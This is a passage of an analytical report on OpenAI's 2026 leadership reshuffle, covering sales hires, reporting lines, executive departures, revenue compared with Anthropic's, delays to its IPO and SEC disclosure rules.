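Suppose a hospital group is considering buying ChatGPT for 5,000 employees. The head of nursing loves it and tells the salesperson that the group will sign by June. Before including the contract in the June forecast, a manager using Rajic's method would ask whether the salesperson has met the finance director and whether the hospital's lawyers have started checking how OpenAI handles patient data. If neither has happened, the deal has a champion but no confirmed buyer or paperwork, and is unlikely to close by June. Checking every deal this way helps the company predict its revenue, which matters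 a great deal once it is publicly traded.

Rajic also judges new salespeople early, by counting first meetings, product demonstrations and the like, because waiting for large contracts can take too long. He removes those who fall behind. This could be hard on OpenAI's sales staff, who told Forlini that years of constant change had already exhausted them. Dresser had also been trying to introduce better reporting, so it is a little unfair to present Rajic as bringing discipline to a team that had none.

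One source wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months. He was still there in December, but it is too early to judge his results. When OpenAI missed its November revenue target, he had been in the job for only three months.

### Brian McCarthy and the new sales team

Rajic's first major hire was Brian McCarthy, whom OpenAI appointed vice-president of worldwide sales in September. *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the position was new. McCarthy had run revenue at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and kept the same job at SpaceX after it acquired Cursor in August.

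McCarthy had worked for Rajic as vice-president of sales at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018. His job is to help build the sales team and win more large customers, including overseas. Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake, Mark Fleming and Jaime Patel, according to a source.

Hiring former colleagues lets a new boss build a team quickly, because they already know how the boss works. Dresser had done something similar with Voss. But people who join to work for a particular boss may leave when that boss does, as Voss did.

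### The empty post of COO

OpenAI does not appear to have appointed another COO by December 2026. The vacancy looks deliberate, since OpenAI hired Rajic as chief revenue officer even though he had been president and COO at both Wiz and Zscaler.

Several people now do the work. Dresser inherited only some of Lightcap's duties, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Napokon belül két fontos vezető is távozik az OpenAI-tól*. The table shows who seems to do each part of the job now.

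| Part of the COO's job in 2025 | Who does it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales and care of business customers | Rajic |
| Day-to-day business operations | Brockman, with Rajic |
| Data centres and other infrastructure | Brockman |
| Government work | Kwon |
| Expansion abroad | Kwon for agreements with governments, Rajic for sales to companies |
| Partnerships and complex deals | Unclear since Lightcap left |

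OpenAI does not appear to have said who took over Lightcap's complex deals in August, which leaves the main gap in the last row. Friar is a plausible guess because, as CFO, she would be involved in large deals anyway.

Many companies have no COO. The post is most useful when the chief executive wants one person to coordinate the departments, and at OpenAI Brockman now does most of that coordination.

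### Kwon and OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as an international extension of Stargate, its data-centre programme. Under the original plan, OpenAI would help a country build data centres within its borders, offer its citizens a version of ChatGPT suited to their language and needs, and help set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate. OpenAI said it would coordinate the work with the US government, and presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic" AI before authoritarian countries could spread theirs. The first big project was a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates.

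Local data centres appeal to governments because they can use a model without sending data abroad. A health ministry, for example, may be unwilling or legally unable to send patients' records to another country. The main argument against such deals is that the country still depends on an American company for the model itself.

In April 2026 Simo moved the programme and OpenAI's other government work from Lightcap to Kwon. She did not explain why, but politics may have been part of the reason. In February OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the US Defense Department's classified network, and Field wrote that the new terms with the Pentagon had caused controversy inside and outside the company. Kwon, a former general counsel of OpenAI, is a more natural choice than a head of sales to decide which military uses the company should accept.

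The drawback is that Kwon cannot deliver much of what a government wants by himself. If a country asks for a data centre, ChatGPT for its schools and discounts for its companies, Kwon's group can negotiate the agreement, but Brockman's teams have to build the data centre and adapt ChatGPT, and Rajic's have to sell to the companies. Lightcap directly controlled more of this work in 2025.

Little is public about how the programme has done under Kwon. OpenAI does not appear to have closed it or moved it to another group. The most visible new work with foreign governments has been in security, including the extension of Daybreak to Ukraine, which may be due as much to Brockman's interest in cybersecurity as to Kwon.

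Kwon also gained marketing in April, but business marketing went to Dresser in May. In July he received part of Simo's old job. OpenAI has not published a list of the duties he took on, but Simo's division had included the legal and people teams, and legal work would suit Kwon.

### Where Dan Driscoll fits

On 2 November OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, for the new role of senior counselor for national security modernization. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, and will focus mainly on helping US allies use AI responsibly. He will also explain to OpenAI's teams what national security institutions need.

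Driscoll's work overlaps most with Kwon's, since Kwon is responsible for government work and OpenAI for Countries. Altman, commenting on the appointment, spoke of a chance to "work with other countries to spread the adoption of democratic AI". But OpenAI also said that the appointment builds on Daybreak, which is close to Brockman's plans. Driscoll's reporting line does not appear to be public. He probably belongs to Kwon's group, though a senior adviser could report directly to Altman.

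As Army secretary, Driscoll oversaw nearly a million soldiers, so he knows how a large military organisation buys and uses technology. It is less clear how much he can help OpenAI gain access to the Pentagon, because he left in September after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, and US law temporarily restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments. He was, however, a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance. Focusing on allies makes good use of his experience and avoids some of these difficulties.

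### Friar's job and her boss

Friar took on a share of the oversight of the business side in April, and in July she took on part of the work Simo was permanently giving up. OpenAI has not said exactly what either share contained. Meanwhile, she was preparing for the IPO. In August, she and Brockman presented the company's July growth figures to investors, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧* (杨宸, 2026).

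Before April, Friar reported to Simo, although a CFO normally reports to the chief executive. This would have become awkward after an IPO. In the United States, the chief executive and the CFO of a listed company must each certify its accounts, so Altman would have had to vouch for figures prepared by someone who reported to his deputy.

During Simo's leave, Altman was the obvious person to supervise Friar, and she has most likely reported to him formally since July. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, lists Friar, Brockman and Kwon as the three people who divided Simo's duties, which suggests that Friar and Kwon were Brockman's peers rather than his subordinates.

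### Reporting lines in December 2026

The table covers the same posts as the 2 April table, plus McCarthy's new post. Rajic's reporting line to Brockman is a fairly safe inference, since Brockman runs the revenue organisation and chose Rajic.

| Post | Holder in December 2026 | Reports to | Reported to on 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO of AGI Deployment | Nobody; Simo is a part-time adviser | – | Altman |
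| President | Greg Brockman | Altman | Altman |
| Chief research officer | Mark Chen | Altman | Altman |
| COO | Nobody | – | Simo |
| CFO | Sarah Friar | Altman (probably) | Simo |
| CMO | Split; Colin Fleming has business marketing | Rajic (probably) | Simo (probably) |
| CSO | Jason Kwon | Altman (probably) | Simo (probably) |
| CRO | Dali Rajic | Brockman (probably) | Lightcap (probably) |
| Vice-president of worldwide sales | Brian McCarthy | Rajic (probably) | Post did not exist |

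If these inferences are right, more of these executives report to Altman than did in April, although he hired Simo partly to have less to manage. There is also one fewer manager between him and the head of sales, since Rajic has only Brockman above him, while Dresser had both Lightcap and Simo in April.

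## Was the reshuffle illness, planning or instability?

People have explained the reshuffle in three ways. Two executives may have happened to be ill while a third was changing jobs, OpenAI's founders may have deliberately taken more authority for themselves before a stock market listing, or the company may be unable to keep its senior managers. Illness explains most of what happened on 3 April. From mid-May Brockman was consolidating his position, though probably without a plan made in advance, and the number of people who left suggests some instability too.

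### What each explanation predicts

If only illness and coincidence caused the reshuffle, the stand-ins should have remained temporary until Simo decided not to come back, and most healthy executives should have stayed. If OpenAI planned to concentrate authority, it should have moved duties to the founders even where nobody was ill, left some posts empty, and made the big changes before filing for a listing. If the company cannot keep managers, people should have left from many departments, including those the reshuffle did not touch, and recent hires should have left quickly.

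Illness explains the memo itself well. Both illnesses were real and long-standing, and Hinchliffe called it a "sad coincidence" that two executives had faced serious health problems so soon before starting such jobs. Lightcap's move looks planned, since negotiations over DeployCo were already under way.

Illness explains the later changes less well. In mid-May OpenAI told Wired that it still expected Simo to return, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). But the company made Brockman's control of products official that same day, eight weeks before Simo gave up her job. Illness also cannot explain why Brockman replaced Dresser.

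### Who left in 2026

By 11 August, Forlini had listed eight senior people who had left or stepped down since April. With the exits that other reporters covered, the total for the year is at least 15.

| When in 2026 | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hannah Wong | Chief communications officer |
| April | Kate Rouch | CMO |
| April | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora |
| April | Kevin Weil | Vice-president, OpenAI for Science |
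| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Chief technology officer, business applications |
| June | Barret Zoph | Head of enterprise sales |
| July | Fidji Simo | CEO of AGI Deployment (now a part-time adviser) |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Leader of safety teams |
| By mid-August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics |
| By mid-August | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist |
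| August | Brad Lightcap | Special projects, formerly COO |
| August | Denise Dresser | CRO |
| August | Kaylin Voss | Head of sales in the Americas |
| August | Chris Malone | Head of data centres |

Some of these exits have obvious causes. Simo and Rouch were ill, and Peebles ran an app that OpenAI had cancelled the month before. The exits of Heidecke and Agarwal are harder to explain, because safety belonged to Chen's side of the company and had nothing to do with Simo's leave.

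Sales looks like the least stable part of the company. Zoph left in June after five months, and in August Dresser left after eight months and Voss after five. Zoph had left OpenAI once before, in late 2024, to join Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Losing three sales leaders in one summer fits the instability explanation, though at least one of them, Dresser, probably left because Brockman wanted someone else.

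Simo's April memo changed the duties of eight executives, including her own. Three of the eight, Brockman, Friar and Kwon, still held full-time posts in December. If Altman is included, because Simo mentioned him as Lightcap's new boss, the count is four out of nine. Briggs's status is unclear. He was only ever interim head of marketing, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether he is still there.

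Of the eight executives who ran OpenAI's main departments under Altman on 2 April, four had given up their full-time posts by December. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) found that 15.8% of chief executives at large US companies left their posts each year between 1992 and 2007. At that rate, a team of eight would lose about one member in eight months, and would lose four or more by chance less than one time in a hundred.

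However, two of the four were ill. Among the other six, only Lightcap and Dresser left. At least two people would leave a team of six by chance about one time in eight, so two exits is high but not extraordinary. The comparison is rough because it uses the rate for chief executives, and heads of sales tend to change jobs more often. It also excludes the layer below, where most of the people in the table worked.

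### "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant"

Brockman defended the company in a CNBC interview on 17 August, four days after OpenAI announced Dresser's exit. According to 杨宸, he said that the changes were not really abnormal, and that people examine every departure unusually closely because OpenAI attracts so much attention. He argued that a company has different leadership teams at different stages, but said "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", as quoted by Parekh.

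He is right about the attention. Other AI companies were losing leaders too. Forlini noted that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the same week that Lightcap announced his departure. But Brockman and Altman have been less constant than he suggested, given the crisis of 2023 and Brockman's long leave in 2024.

Field presented the opposing view on The Verge's podcast. Her sources, who study how technology companies go public, agreed that senior management often changes before a listing. But they found it unusual for so many top executives to leave in so short a time, because companies know how bad that looks. Parekh, who is much more positive about the changes, also calls it unusual for them to come so close together.

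The sources have the better argument. Most of the departures have ordinary explanations individually, as Brockman said, but that does not explain why they came so close together. A company in full control of its timing would be unlikely to announce the exits of its former COO and its head of sales two days apart. This timing also counts against a carefully staged plan.

### Did the founders plan it?

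Parekh makes the best case for planning. He thinks the pattern looks like "a deliberate re-planting of responsibilities", in which OpenAI changed from a research laboratory with celebrity executives into a company with a single operator, focused on revenue. OpenAI did not replace Simo or appoint a new COO, and Brockman chose the new head of sales himself, which is consistent with Parekh's view.

Field disagrees about the intention. She said Brockman used gaps that other people left, and that it was "not like he had this master plan of amassing power". Her account is more convincing, at least for the spring. Nobody could have planned Simo's relapse, and if Altman had wanted Brockman to run products all along, he would not have hired Simo to do it in 2025.

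The dates don't fit a plan very well either. A company reorganizing its management for investors would want to finish before filing, but Simo, Lightcap and Dresser all left after OpenAI filed its draft listing documents in June. The founders also gained authority unequally. Almost all the reassigned duties went to Brockman, and Altman had given up some of his own in March.

Parekh and Field also mention savings on executive salaries, which would make the accounts look better. These savings can't have mattered much. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, or nearly $150 million a day. Even if the five departing executives had cost the company $100 million a year in total, a full year's savings would have been less than one day's loss.

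Research shows that senior management changes are common in companies approaching a stock market listing. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans until after they went public. The companies mostly stayed in the same line of business, but many of their managers changed. This supports Brockman's claim that different stages have different teams.

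Leadership changes at start-ups usually move control away from founders. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s and found that fewer than a quarter of founding chief executives were still in charge when their companies went public. Investors often want an experienced manager at that point. OpenAI had already hired two experienced managers, Simo and Dresser, and then went back to a founder.

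Wasserman studied young, small companies, so the findings may not apply to OpenAI, which was more than ten years old and had thousands of employees. Neither study measured how many executives leave in a single summer, so neither can show whether OpenAI's cluster of departures was normal.

Brockman seems to have acted on opportunities more than on a plan. He took over the products because of Simo's illness, but by July, when he presumably began looking for a new sales chief, he was deliberately choosing who should run the company. The consolidation therefore caused some of the instability. Dresser is the clearest example, and Voss may be another.

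### How the business did

OpenAI's business grew quickly but unevenly during the same months. The table shows its annualised revenue, with estimates for June and July. According to Parekh, this revenue rose by about 35% between the end of June and late August, when it passed $40 billion, so it must have been about $30 billion in June. 杨宸 reports growth of 20% in July, which gives about $36 billion for that month.

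| Month | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $24 billion | Reported |
| June 2026 | About $30 billion | Estimate |
| July 2026 | About $36 billion | Estimate |
| August 2026 | Just over $40 billion | Reported |
| September 2026 | About $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors |
| November 2026 | About $50 billion | Reported |

The June estimate agrees with OpenAI's statement, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. Growth then seems to have stopped, since the figure for the end of November is about the same as September's and Constantin cites reports that sales growth has stalled.

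Annualised revenue is an unreliable measure because it can multiply a single good month by twelve. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Quarterly revenue is more reliable. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, "rebounding from a period of slower growth", according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

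Business customers drove most of the increase. According to a Chinese report, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), Friar said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%, and that each now made up about half of the total. These figures are consistent with each other. If business revenue was about $2.5 billion of the second quarter's $6.7 billion and then doubled, while the remaining $4.2 billion grew 20%, the third-quarter total would be about $10 billion, split almost evenly.

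Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, says instead that the number of business customers doubled in the quarter. This is probably a mistake, because Radar Digital, summarising the same Financial Times report, says annualised revenue from businesses doubled, which matches Friar's account.

Anthropic was still ahead. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives both companies' results and growth rates, from which the earlier quarters' results can be calculated.

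| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $5.7 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | About $11.5 billion |
| July to September | $10 billion | $17 billion |

OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in the spring, then roughly kept pace in the third quarter, when both companies grew by a little under 50%. The real revenue gap is probably smaller than the reported one, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a partner sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $30, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $70.

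The difference in losses is much larger. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. Excluding items such as shares given to employees, Anthropic made a profit equal to 15% of its revenue, while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. It had earned about $22.4 billion by the end of September, which leaves $12.6 billion for the last quarter, or an annualised rate of about $50 billion. The 2026 forecast therefore allows for almost no growth after September. The 2027 forecast requires more than twice that $50 billion rate.

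### Why revenue cannot show what the reshuffle did

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the third-quarter recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and the greater focus on agents that Brockman wanted. The quarterly results therefore don't show that Brockman alone caused the recovery, or that the disruption caused the weak second quarter.

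Judging the management by revenue also gives different results depending on the dates chosen. Revenue grew by only about 18% in the second quarter, when Brockman was taking over products, and by nearly half in the third, when Simo, Lightcap and Dresser left. It was flat in October and November, after the new team had settled in. Growth was fastest while executives were leaving, so these figures are a poor measure of the management.

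To measure the effect of an executive's absence, economists need many companies and absences unrelated to how the business is doing. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) got both for *Do CEOs Matter?* by using Danish records to link almost 13,000 companies with their chief executives' hospital stays between 1996 and 2012. They then compared how a company did while its chief executive was in hospital with how it did when the same person was in good health.

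Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people, and OpenAI is a growing company in such an industry. But the economists found no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital.

An earlier paper by the same economists, with the same main title, examined company performance after deaths in the chief executive's family. Profitability fell by about 20% in the two years after the death of a child and by about 15% after the death of a spouse, which suggests that a distracted chief executive can reduce a company's profits.

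This research is hard to apply to Simo, because she had "CEO" in her title but was Altman's deputy, and he stayed at work. The Danish results suggest that her absence did some harm if she counts as a chief executive, but had little or no effect if she counts as another senior executive. Her authority was closer to that of the second group, although few deputies in small Danish companies are likely to have run as much of the business as she did.

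The study has other limits. Most of the companies were small or medium-sized, and the hospital stays usually lasted days, while Simo was away for three months before she gave up the job. An average over thousands of companies cannot show what happened at one of them. The research makes it plausible that losing Simo hurt OpenAI, but it cannot separate any damage from the effects of the new models and price cuts that came in the same quarter.

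### When OpenAI will go public

In April Altman reportedly wanted to list the company in 2026, despite Friar's doubts, but the timetable has since moved closer to her view. On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration document for an IPO, to the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It had not decided when to list.

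Three weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman himself ruled out 2026 and gave a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety," he told Fortune, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast.

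Garfinkle thinks the safety fears are valid, but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Her suspicion is reasonable. In June, more than two months before Coxon resigned, OpenAI was already reported to be considering a delay, so safety cannot have been the only reason.

Anthropic's listing also can't have caused the delay, although Kitson's December article presents it as the cause. Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and on 4 November Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Anthropic's listing may have made investors more demanding, and by 1 December the Financial Times was reporting an IPO date in the first half of 2027.

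Meanwhile OpenAI was struggling to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November. The Information reported that OpenAI could burn through $40 billion in 2027, in which case the full $20 billion would last about six months. The company can wait for a better moment to list, but not for long unless it finds other money.

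No public evidence shows that Altman changed his mind because of Friar. Valuation, safety and weak investor demand are better documented reasons. But Friar kept her job after the disagreement, and in July she took on some of Simo's work. If the founders had been removing everyone who opposed them, she would have been an obvious candidate.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its S-1 by early December. The SEC reviews a draft in private, and the company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 2 November and its shares were trading 17 days later, so the public may get only a few weeks to study OpenAI's accounts before trading starts.

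### What a listed company would have had to disclose

Much of the uncertainty about the reshuffle exists because OpenAI is a private company. A company listed in the United States must report changes among its directors and top officers to the SEC under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, usually within four business days.

The rule applies when certain people retire, resign or lose their posts. It covers the chief executive, the president, the chief financial, accounting and operating officers, and anyone doing a similar job. It also covers the "named executive officers", normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executives. The company must disclose the departure and its date. When it appoints someone to one of the main posts, it must also describe the person's background and the main terms of their pay.

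If OpenAI had been publicly listed in April, it would have had to report Lightcap's move because he was giving up the post of COO, even though he was staying at the company. A filing about a decision made on Friday 3 April would have been due by the following Thursday. The requirement would very probably have covered Simo and Dresser too if they were among the best-paid executives. A temporary leave can also require a filing. SEC staff have said, for example, that a company must report when a CFO temporarily hands over the duties to someone else.

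Item 5.02 would not have covered most of the people in the table of departures. It doesn't require a listed company to report the departure of its head of safety or head of ethics unless that person is one of its best-paid executives. Investors might care a great deal about such a departure, but they would have to learn of it from the company's announcements or from journalists.

The rule would not have settled the most interesting questions either. It requires a company to describe the circumstances when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, but not to say why an officer left. If OpenAI had been listed, it could have reported Dresser's resignation in one sentence without mentioning Brockman's call.

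Pay details might have revealed more about Dresser's departure. Item 5.02 requires a company to disclose significant new pay agreements with its top executives, including severance. A large payment would have suggested that OpenAI wanted Dresser to go, since companies rarely pay people much to leave voluntarily. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its public S-1 will have to include what it paid its top executives in 2026, and may also have to cover up to two highly paid executives who left that year.
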